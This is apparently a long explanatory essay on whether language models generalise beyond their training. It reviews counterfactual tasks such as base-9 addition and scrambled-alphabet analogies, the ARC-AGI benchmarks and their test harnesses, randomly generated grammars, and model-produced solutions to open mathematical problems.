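Scores fell least, by 6 to 10 points, on finding the subject and verb in sentences with a changed word order. In chess, GPT-4 did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, although it always correctly identified where the swapped pieces started.

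In arithmetic, GPT-4 failed one comprehension check in ten, which is too few to explain its low score. Errors at that rate in each of two columns would still have left about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of its sums correct, roughly twice its actual score. Misunderstanding is harder to rule out for weaker models. GPT-3.5 passed only 26 per cent of the checks for programs that count from 1, so it may have scored 11 per cent on the programs themselves only because it did not follow the instruction.

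### Harder, or only less familiar?

A person adding in base 9 would also make more mistakes. Column addition is a general procedure, but people carry it out with a memorised table of one-digit sums, and in base 9 they must translate some of the entries. For example, 7 + 2 is written as 10. A solver could therefore follow a general procedure and still do worse under the changed rule.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, note that people also reason more reliably when the content of a problem supports the correct inference. The argument "corgis are reptiles and reptiles are plants, so corgis are plants" lacks this support because, although it is valid, its premises and conclusion are false.

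Wu and colleagues hypothesise in reply that people can adapt to new conditions if they have enough time. They also concede that they could not always make the two versions equally difficult. For example, sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and a musician may transpose a tune by first recalling it in its usual key, which adds a step.

A gap in scores between the usual rule and a changed one is thus weak evidence of recitation. Comparing changed rules with each other is more informative. Base 9 is closer to base 10 than base 8 is, and a general procedure should work about equally well in both. But GPT-4 scored 60.2 per cent in base 8, which programmers often use, and 38.6 per cent in base 9. It also did better in base 16, another base common in programming, than in base 11. Among five altered guitar tunings, it did best with the one that guitarists use most. Exposure in training explains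 this pattern better than difficulty does.

In the compass task, turning the compass by 180 degrees raised the score of Google's PaLM 2 from 84 to 91 per cent but lowered GPT-4's from 98 to 9. The turned version cannot be very hard in itself, because PaLM 2 could do it despite being weaker than GPT-4 on most tasks. GPT-4 had passed every comprehension check, so it probably kept reverting to the usual directions.

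However, a model with a strong habit may still have the general skill. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose to 88.4 per cent, against 99.9 in base 10, and the gap shrank from 60 points to about 12. Wu and colleagues emphasise that the gap did not close, but the examples evidently corrected whatever had caused most of it.

### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

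The longest-running dispute over a changed rule concerns analogies between strings of letters. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these as a small, idealised domain for studying how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such problems to GPT-3 and to 57 students. GPT-3 beat the students' average on most types of problem, according to Lewis and Mitchell (2024) in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that GPT-3 seemed to have an emergent ability to reason by analogy, meaning one it had acquired without being directly trained for it.

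Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that similar problems might be on the internet. They scrambled the alphabet, and the GPT models did worse. The preprint of *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2024) gives an example with the same scrambled alphabet, which begins x y l k w b f z t and later contains the run j r q a h v g m. If q a h v changes to q a h m, what should k w b f change to? In this alphabet, m comes two places after v and t comes two places after f, so the answer is k w b t.

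Lewis and Mitchell also recruited 263 people and tested them on changed alphabets. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with other symbols. Averaged over all alphabets, including the usual one, people solved 75 per cent of the simplest problems, which were like the i j k l example. GPT-3 solved 49 per cent, GPT-4 45 and GPT-3.5 35. People did about as well with the changed alphabets as with the usual one, while the models' scores fell sharply.

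For simple problems, this result answers the objection about difficulty, because people found the changed versions no harder. The answer does not extend to problems that needed one further adjustment, such as carrying a pattern over from letters to numbers. People averaged only 36 per cent on these, and they too did much worse with symbols.

#### The reply about counting

In the published version of their paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argue that GPT-4 failed at counting rather than analogy. To see that m comes two places after v in the scrambled alphabet, a solver must count positions, and language models were known to count badly. When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were in that alphabet, it was right 10.8 per cent of the time.

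They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. It used code to turn letters into positions without being told to. In the example above, v is at position 15 and m at 17, counting from 0, so the rule is to add 2 to the last position. With this help GPT-4 did about as well as people, solving 70 of 120 problems in the preprint.

GPT-4 without code solved 21.7 per cent of the problems. The version with code solved 22.5 per cent when Webb and colleagues told it not to use code, so using code accounted for its better results. Asking GPT-4 without code to write out its reasoning helped, but it still scored well below people.

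The problems had been online before the training cut-off of this version of GPT-4, so the researchers also tried a new scrambled alphabet. GPT-4 with code did about equally well on it, so memory of the published answers does not explain the improvement.

#### What each side established

Lewis and Mitchell showed that the ability reported in 2023 was fragile. They tested the models as the original study had, without code or written reasoning, and changing the alphabet alone lowered the models' scores. This does not show that GPT-3 had solved the original problems by retrieving similar ones, because a model could infer the rule correctly and then fail to find the right letter in the changed alphabet.

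Webb and colleagues showed that this does happen, at least with a fully scrambled alphabet and GPT-4. Their explanation fits Lewis and Mitchell's simplest problems less well, since most of these require only the neighbouring letter. Lewis and Mitchell had checked whether the models could give the letter before or after a given one, and the models generally did well. But these checks did not test whether a model could tell from an example that two letters were neighbours, so they do not rule out the same weakness.

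Counting also cannot explain a second result from Lewis and Mitchell. The 2023 study had included digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids with a missing entry that the solver works out from the patterns in the rows and columns. The format was invented for that study, so copies were unlikely to be online. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, later confirmed the study's matrix result with Mixtral-8x7B, an open model. The missing entry had always been at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while people's rose from 72 to 77. GPT-4 could still say where the gap was in all nine positions. Its success therefore depended on the layout, even though it could hardly have memorised the problems.

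One may also object that the code turned an unfamiliar problem about letters into a familiar one about numbers. Webb and colleagues accept this description, but reply that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 chose the restatement itself. This is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4 with code could solve analogies, but the 2023 claim was about a model without code.

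In ten of the preprint's problems, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence with a letter two places on. It got nine wrong, using a distance of one without running code to check. It got the tenth right after checking the distance with code. The model lacked the skill of counting here, but it also reverted to the usual pattern of adjacent letters.

#### Newer models on the same problems

*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five newer models on the scrambled-alphabet problems, with 600 problems for each distance between letters.

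| Model | One place apart (per cent) | Two places apart (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

The people in Webb and colleagues' study solved 51.5 per cent of the problems with letters two places apart. This score suggests that how easily adults carry an analogy over to a new domain depends on the domain, although *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can* (2026) describes such transfer as easy for adults. Four of the five models now score higher than these people did, and GPT-5.4 makes hardly any mistakes.

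Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet, and the problems have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them. Still, if exposure alone were enough to solve them, GLM-5.3 should have done better.

Some of the low scores may come from marking that accepts only the intended rule. Suppose that x k l y w becomes x y l k w in the scrambled alphabet above. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but a solver could also infer that the second and fourth letters change places. Both rules fit the example, but they give different answers for h r q a j. Webb and colleagues found that 38 per cent of GPT-4's errors when it could run code followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39 per cent of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

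The problem was worst when the solver had to repair a sequence with letters two places apart. In the preprint, GPT-4 with code got all ten of these sequences wrong, each time by following a valid alternative rule. Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer. Qwen3.8-27B scored 3 per cent on these sequences and GLM-5.3 scored 7 per cent, but at least some of the answers marked wrong may have been reasonable.

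### Stating the rule or leaving it to be inferred

An analogy requires the solver to infer a rule. When a question states the new rule, there should be less doubt about which answer is correct, though this depends on how well the test writer has thought through the rule.

In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two Qwen2.5 models after reinforcement learning on competition mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 74.8 per cent of ordinary problems but only 41.2 per cent of problems with a counterfactual premise. The 3-billion-parameter model solved 64.2 per cent and 36.0 per cent, respectively.

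In one of these problems, the model had to count the divisors of 12 under a new definition. Since 12 = 2² × 3¹, the usual method adds 1 to each exponent and multiplies the results, giving 3 × 2 = 6. The new definition required adding the results instead, giving 3 + 2 = 5. The model found the right exponents but then multiplied, clearly following the usual rule instead of the new one.

Other items are less convincing. In one, models were told to define average speed as time divided by distance and find the speed of a car that travels 120 km in 2 hours. The expected answer was 1/60 km/h, but dividing hours by kilometres gives hours per kilometre. A model that answered 60 km/h may have ignored the new definition or given the only answer that made sense in km/h.

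Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro invented the premises and wrote the solutions. Three doctoral students checked 50 items and judged about 93 per cent unambiguous and 95 per cent solvable. Flaws at that rate cannot explain a fall of 34 points, but the students did not assess whether the recorded answers were right. The test also has no comprehension check, so it cannot distinguish models that missed the premise from models that could not apply it. Chen and colleagues compare only the trained models on the two sets, so the scores do not show that reinforcement learning caused the weakness.

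#### Changing one part of a game at a time

*Absurd World* uses a much easier task, in which the model reads the commentary on a football penalty shootout, with five shots per side, and names the winner. It tests 14 models on 100 games in each version. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, with the changed part of the game in brackets and the ordinary models grouped by price.

| Models | Usual game | Goals earn ice cream (symbols) | Players shoot a net at a ball (symbols) | Lowest score wins (rules) | Misses score (actions) |
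|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cheaper models | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.2 | 95.6 |
| Seven more expensive models | 93.7 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 91.0 | 84.6 |
| Two models trained for extended reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Changing the symbols kept the game's structure the same and made almost no difference on average. Scoring the misses had the largest effect. Among the more expensive models, though, half of the loss came from Google's Gemma 2 27B, which fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while two others lost only one point and one lost nothing.

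Gemma 2 must have applied the new rule in some games. A model that counted the hits as usual would name the wrong winner in every game except a draw. Since hits and misses were equally likely, about 25 per cent of games should end in a draw, so such a model would score about 25 per cent. The authors also found that the models were more uncertain about their wrong answers, but accept that this does not establish a bias towards the real game.

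In a second experiment, the prompt included three solved games, and nearly all the models did worse, even under the usual rules. The researchers drew both the examples and the questions from the harder half of the games, so the lower scores do not show that the examples did harm. The result therefore need not conflict with the one for base-9 addition, where examples helped.

#### Changed arithmetic with and without the rule

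*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) directly compares stated and inferred rules. It takes short calculations from GSM8K and changes the arithmetic in nine ways, such as exchanging two digits, reversing the digits of every number or adding a constant to each result. A program generates new items for each test, so a model cannot have memorised them. The model receives the rule, solved examples, or both.

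| What GPT-5 received | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Neither rule nor examples | 19.8 |
| 8 examples | 73.3 |
| 512 examples | 87.2 |
| The rule | 83.7 |
| The rule and 512 examples | 96.4 |

The first row is not zero because the usual answer is still correct for about a fifth of the items. For instance, exchanging 1 and 2 does not affect 3 + 4 = 7. GPT-5 scored 83.7 per cent with the rule alone. Even if it got all the unaffected items right, it solved about 80 per cent of the items on which the rule mattered.

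Adding examples to the rule removed more than three quarters of GPT-5's remaining errors. The short description may have left some details unclear, such as whether to exchange the digits in the answer as well as in the question. If so, part of the drop in accuracy under a stated rule comes from the rule's wording rather than from a tendency to fall back on ordinary arithmetic.

Most models did better when given only the rule than when given 512 examples without it. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 71 per cent with the rule and about 47 per cent with the examples. Further training in ordinary mathematics could make it harder for a model to infer the rule from examples. With 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5 7B scored 34.7 per cent, while the version specialised in mathematics scored 20.4 per cent, about what it would get by ignoring the examples.

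When given few examples, the models often made the error of giving the ordinary answer, like the 89 in base-9 addition, but with more examples their errors came from misapplying the new rule, like the 90.

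## Tasks with an unfamiliar structure

A model that has memorised a solution template can solve every version of a task that has the same structure. If the rules are changed, the task still consists mostly of familiar steps. Designers of structurally novel tasks try to remove both of these advantages, but they must then show that the solution steps are absent from the training data, which they cannot inspect for commercial models.

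### Making the steps new

The simplest precaution is to keep the test items secret. A model cannot have memorised their answers unless someone leaks them. But secrecy does not make the steps for solving them new. For example, a secret set of two-digit sums still requires only ordinary addition.

Designers can also invent every item by hand and discard any that resemble existing ones. However, they will discard only the items whose resemblance they notice, and a model's training text contains far more puzzles than any designer has seen.

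Generating rules at random gives a firmer guarantee of novelty, because the designer can calculate how unlikely it is that the same set already exists. But the generator always uses the same building blocks, so only their combination is new.

If a model's training data is public, researchers can search it. This works well for chess, because a position either occurs in a collection of games or does not. Most tasks are harder to search for. The standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues examined missed nearly all the reworded copies of known programming problems, and the wording of a solution method varies even more than that of a problem.

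### A grid puzzle step by step

ARC-AGI is the best-known attempt to combine hand-made items with hidden test sets. It began in 2019 as Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since added two more versions. Each puzzle in the first two versions gives a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells, each in one of ten colours, which language models usually receive as digits.

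Here is a miniature puzzle of this kind, with grids of only one row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 3 3 5 0 0 | 3 3 5 3 3 |
| Example 2 | 0 3 5 0 0 | 0 3 5 3 0 |
| Test | 4 0 5 0 0 | ? |

The 0s are the background, and the 5 looks like a dividing line, because it never moves. In example 1, the rule could be to copy the left side or to mirror it, since both give 3 3 5 3 3. Example 2 rules out copying, which would have given 0 3 5 0 3. The test replaces the 3 with a 4, so the solver must also decide that the rule applies to any colour. Mirroring then gives 4 0 5 0 4. Guessing almost never works in a real puzzle, because perhaps hundreds of cells must all be right.

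The puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, a small set of basic ideas that people do not learn at school. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists four kinds: objects persist and can collide; shapes have symmetries, insides and outsides; things fall and bounce; and some objects pursue goals. A solver therefore already has the idea of mirroring. As with the invented operation of reversing a number and then adding, the puzzle is new in which ideas it combines and how.

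The foundation publishes some puzzles for practice and hides the rest in two sets. It uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, so the companies' servers receive those puzzles. It reserves the fully private set for its competitions, where programs run offline.

Willison (2024) quotes Chollet as saying that scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0 per cent with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5 per cent with GPT-4o in 2024. The winner of the 2020 competition had already solved about 20 per cent of the private puzzles without a language model, by trying combinations of hand-written operations.

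Some later programs clearly did not rely on stored puzzles. CompressARC, one of the 2025 prizewinners, starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle's examples. It solved 20 per cent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a system that uses no neural network and searches for short programs that reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles in the harder ARC-AGI-2. These results show that a solver can work out some of the rules from the examples alone. However, the systems' designers knew the puzzle format and could build in suitable assumptions. Chollet wanted evaluations to take this kind of preparation into account.

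### Practising the format without seeing the answers

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained for extended reasoning, scored 75.7 per cent on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains that this set of 100 puzzles was used to check for overfitting, meaning success that depends on details of the training items. OpenAI had trained o3 on public ARC puzzles, but the test used different ones. The result is therefore good evidence that o3 was not relying on stored answers, though it does not show how well o3 would have done without that training.

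A model might solve the miniature puzzle because it has stored the answer 4 0 5 0 4. It might instead recognise the type of puzzle, having seen many about mirroring across a line. Or it might have practised forming hypotheses about grids and checking them against the examples, which would let it find rules it has never seen. A hidden test set rules out only the stored answer. Recognising the type of puzzle still reuses a template, whereas checking hypotheses is a general method, even if the model can use it only on grids.

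ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation released in March 2025, kept the format but required more steps. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The best competition entry that year solved 24.03 per cent of the hidden puzzles. Commercial models were already ahead, according to ARC Prize (2025), with Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 37.6 per cent and a system that repeatedly revised the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro scoring 54 per cent.

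The same analysis, published in December 2025, gives a reason to suspect that models had practised the format. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" and described the digit 6 as magenta. ARC's displays use these colours for those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. The foundation concluded that the model's training data must have included a lot of ARC material. It could not tell whether Google had included this material deliberately, or how much it helped.

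This observation is good evidence that the model recognised the format, but weak evidence of anything more. The colour code appears in public software and in discussions of the puzzles, so a model could learn it without solving any puzzles. The fact that 3 means green also doesn't help in finding a puzzle's rule. Still, the foundation describes a plausible way for practice to raise scores. A developer could have a model invent and solve new puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and then train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, the model might have practised rules that closely resemble those in the hidden set, without ever having seen the hidden puzzles.

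Scores have risen a long way since. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that in the December 2026 competition results, Yi-Chia Chen's entry solved 91.25 per cent of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and four teams passed 85 per cent. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's system ran offline on the hidden part of the test, so stored answers cannot explain its score unless the puzzles had leaked.

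A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. This is higher than the previous year's winning score, although the two scores may not come from the same puzzles. A model that small contains very little knowledge of the world, so most of its success presumably came from training on puzzles of this kind.

Other entries searched for the rule more explicitly. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that scored 87.22 per cent on the same leaderboard. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs that transform the grids, and another step inspects and revises their answers. A program that reproduces every example is a rule that people can read and run, but it may not be the rule the designer intended.

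### Games with no stated rules or goal

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The model receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and then receives the next grid. The prompt contains an instruction to win the game but no explanation of how to do so. The model has to find out by experiment which shape it controls, what the other shapes do and what completes a level. Later levels combine the mechanics introduced in earlier ones.

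The foundation set up a studio to make the games by hand. Its designers avoided similarities with existing video games and identified each game by a four-character code, so that no name could hint at the goal. They also compared the games with one another, and considered two too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs combined.

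This test is lenient. If each game needs a program of 100 lines, the pair fails only if a shared program would be no longer than 100 lines, which means the second game needs no extra code. Two games with 80 lines in common would need 120 lines and would pass. The test also compares the games only with each other, so the designers must still judge whether the games differ from everything in a model's training data.

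The hidden games are a further safeguard. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones, half of them semi-private and half fully private, whereas in ARC-AGI-2 public puzzles outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. The foundation also made the hidden games harder and gave them mostly different mechanics, so that practising the public ones would help less. This seems to have partly worked. ARC Prize (2026), announcing the competition's first interim prizes, mentions that one winner found results on the public games a poor guide to the hidden-set score. The announcement also says the hidden games "can't be memorized", which is true of the games themselves but not of mechanics they share with other games.

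#### How the scoring works

A model could win some of these games by trying everything. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition did roughly this, exploring as many actions as they could to find a winning combination. ARC-AGI-3 therefore scores players on how few actions they need. If a typical successful person completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above the human score. Taking twice as many actions as the person gives 25 per cent, and ten times as many gives 1 per cent.

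Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that completed only the first level of every game, just within this limit, would score (1/5)² × 1/15, or about 0.27 per cent. A model can therefore score below 1 per cent even if it solves more than one level in a hundred.

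The human comparison also needs care. The foundation reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

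### Forgetting between moves

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, all four leading models that the foundation tested scored below 1 per cent on the semi-private games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better that spring. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* (2026) reports that the foundation studied 160 of their games and attributed the low scores to recurring reasoning errors.

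In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on tasks in a new format. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that the same model had scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. A reader could easily conclude from these scores that models had mastered a familiar format but could not do tasks in a new one.

OpenAI found another cause in the harness, the software that controls a model's input, memory and permitted actions during a test. The foundation's harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted history with summaries, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced only a sixth as much output.

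This change only let the model use what it had already worked out during play, as a human player does without trying. It gave the model no outside information about the games and did not alter its weights. The low score was therefore partly a failure to remember, which the test had no control condition to reveal. The harness does not fully explain the low score, however, because even with both changes and on the easier public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person.

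One also cannot assume that the March models would have done well with a better memory. The foundation's technical report describes a harness from Duke University that lets a model search its own history with Python code. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0 per cent on another. The report cites this as evidence that specially built harnesses do not carry over to unseen games. But the Duke researchers had built theirs around three other games, so it did carry over to one new game. This shows that the model's original 0 per cent on that game was not due to an inability to find the rules.

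Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings as fair because they were available to every customer and nobody had developed them for the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that he also saw "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses separately because they measure different things. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the company's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long histories.

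ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) gives the clearest comparison, on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort of GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness (per cent) | Provider Adapter (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

How long the model reasons before each move greatly affects its score with the Standard harness but hardly affects it with the Provider Adapter. This would make sense if the model spent most of the extra reasoning rediscovering what it had already found. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. There can have been little private reasoning to preserve in that setting, so the fuller history of the game probably mattered too.

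As TNW points out, many reports compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness alone, the score still rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in two months, an eightfold increase that a change of harness cannot explain.

The difference between harnesses remained large in later models. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the Standard harness and 100 per cent with the adapter, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 and 97.5 per cent. The choice of harness can change the ranking, since Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest Standard score, 81.2 per cent, but does not lead with the adapter. It also affects the gaps between models. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points with the Standard harness and by less than three with the adapter.

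The result with the adapter is more informative about memorisation. If the game was new to the model, its success must come from what it learned while playing, even if it succeeded because it could consult its earlier moves. A failure caused by a harness that discards the model's work is weak evidence of whether the model can find an unfamiliar rule.

### How a new format becomes familiar

That condition becomes harder to meet over time. Before the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, developers could have trained models on only the few of its 25 public games that had appeared in the preview. Since then, any developer has been able to study all 25, create similar games and train models on those. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to exclude systems specially prepared for the benchmark from its official leaderboard. But it cannot inspect the training data of commercial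 models, so it cannot know how much they were trained on similar games.

The semi-private games could also have leaked, because the foundation has sent them to the companies' servers each time it tested a new model. Its technical report acknowledges a small risk of this. There is no evidence that they have leaked, and GPT-6 Astra's behaviour suggests that it was learning during play. According to ARC Prize, the model summarised the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. A model that already knew the games would have had less need to do this, though one that had practised on similar games might well do the same.

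Leaks to AI companies are less of a concern in the offline competition, which uses the fully private games. Its winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent. Frieder's system, which scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, can learn such games without any change to its weights. The model tests its guesses about the rules with short series of actions, then writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to files it can read later. One of the selected submissions used weights from earlier reinforcement learning, so even this result does not separate learning during play from practice beforehand.

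The earlier versions followed the same pattern. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, describes each version as a response to weaknesses revealed by progress on the previous one. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years and ARC-AGI-2 for less than two. By September 2026, six months after the release of ARC-AGI-3, a model had scored nearly 100 per cent on it. Better models surely account for some of this acceleration, since their scores also rose over the same period on tasks unrelated to grids. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) instead emphasises work aimed at the benchmark itself. Both probably contributed, but the scores don't show how much each did.

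Designers could fairly easily test whether practice with the format helps models solve the grid puzzles. They could disguise the digits, as Khouja and colleagues disguised the letters in linguistics puzzles, or reorder the cells, without changing any of the rules. The foundation has instead chosen to replace the format. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that, like open mathematical problems, require new ideas.

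### Grammars generated at random

Replacing a format by hand takes years, but a program can generate new rules on demand. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with formal grammars, which are sets of rules for building strings of symbols. The model receives a grammar and a string and must decide whether the grammar can produce the string.

In a small example from the paper, S becomes A B, A becomes C D, and B becomes E F. C, D, E and F then become the final symbols t43, t51, t66 and t72, respectively. Starting from S, the rules produce A B, then C D E F, and finally t43 t51 t66 t72, so that string belongs to the language. The string t51 t43 t66 t72 does not, because the rules cannot produce t51 before t43.

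A large grammar has many rules for the same letter, so the solver must search through possible derivations. The benchmark contains 200 random grammars, with up to 500 rules that replace one letter with two, and strings of up to 50 symbols. These grammars are almost certainly new to every model, because even with only 10 letters besides S, there are 11 × 10 × 10 = 1,100 possible rules of this kind and about 2 × 10⁴² ways to choose 20 of them. Counting grammars that differ only in the names of their letters as the same still leaves more than 10³⁵.

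RELIC's randomly generated grammars are new, but computer science textbooks already explain a general procedure for testing whether any such grammar produces a given string. In ARC-AGI the solver has to discover the rule, whereas in RELIC it receives the rules and has to apply a known procedure to them over many steps. RELIC is therefore better at showing whether a model can carry out a general procedure than whether it can find a new one.

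Petty and colleagues tested eight models in April and May 2025. Guessing would give 50 per cent. OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4 per cent, GPT-4.1 mini 63.4 and o4-mini 59.2, while GPT-4.1 scored only 53.9. Three small open models scored slightly below 50. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all fell to about chance as the grammars approached 500 rules. These models are well over a year old, and their scores don't indicate how well GPT-6 Astra would do.

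With standard methods, the work needed to solve the task grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes about eight times as much work. The models wrote more reasoning as the strings grew from one symbol to roughly ten, but then wrote less and less, although they had used only about a tenth of the space available. In the GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, this decline coincided with a change of method. They often derived short strings from the rules, but as the strings got longer they increasingly guessed from features such as length.

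Memorised answers cannot explain the models' successes on short strings, because too many grammars are possible. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, tried the possible ways to split a five-symbol string and found a complete derivation. The failure on long strings does not show that the models lacked a general procedure. They could start one but did not carry it through, and a score near 50 per cent could result from either lacking a procedure or not completing it.

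To check whether the models had simply misunderstood the task, the researchers also trained two small Gemma 3 models on grammars and strings from the benchmark, with the correct answers. Accuracy did not improve significantly, so practice with a format does not always help, at least in models this small. But the training answers were only "yes" or "no", without derivations from which the models could learn the procedure.

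## Problems whose answers nobody knew

Somebody knew the answer to every test item described so far. Even the hidden games of ARC-AGI have designers who know how to win them. But no expert has a solution to an open problem in mathematics, so a model that solves one cannot have recalled the solution from its training data, unless somebody had already found it without the experts hearing of it.

Solving an open problem counts as evidence of generalisation only if the solution is a full proof or an explicit example, because a model that says only that a conjecture is false may have guessed. The solution must also be correct, which is not always obvious at first. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model. Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day and corrected 14, because of sign errors. Many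 of the others come with a version for the proof assistant Lean, so a computer has checked every step.

A correct solution doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may have reused known methods from its training, tried many approaches until one worked, or followed a mathematician's guidance. These possibilities matter to different degrees in three results from 2026.

### Points at distance one

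In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2*n*, because most points have four nearest neighbours and every pair involves two points.

Rescaling the same grid gives more pairs at unit distance. A point has 4 others one grid step away and 12 others five steps away, because 3² + 4² = 5² adds eight slanting directions to the four straight ones. Shrinking a large grid until five steps equal one unit therefore gives about 6*n* pairs. At distance 65, which is 5 × 13, there are 36 directions and about 18*n* pairs. With a well-chosen distance for each grid size, the grid gives *n*<sup>1 + *C*/log log *n*</sup> pairs, where *C* is a constant. The exponent slowly falls towards 1 as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement of points could keep it above 1 by a fixed amount.

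In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, the model's construction gives at least *n*<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The factor *n*<sup>0.014</sup> is only about 1.2 when *n* is a million, but it grows without limit.

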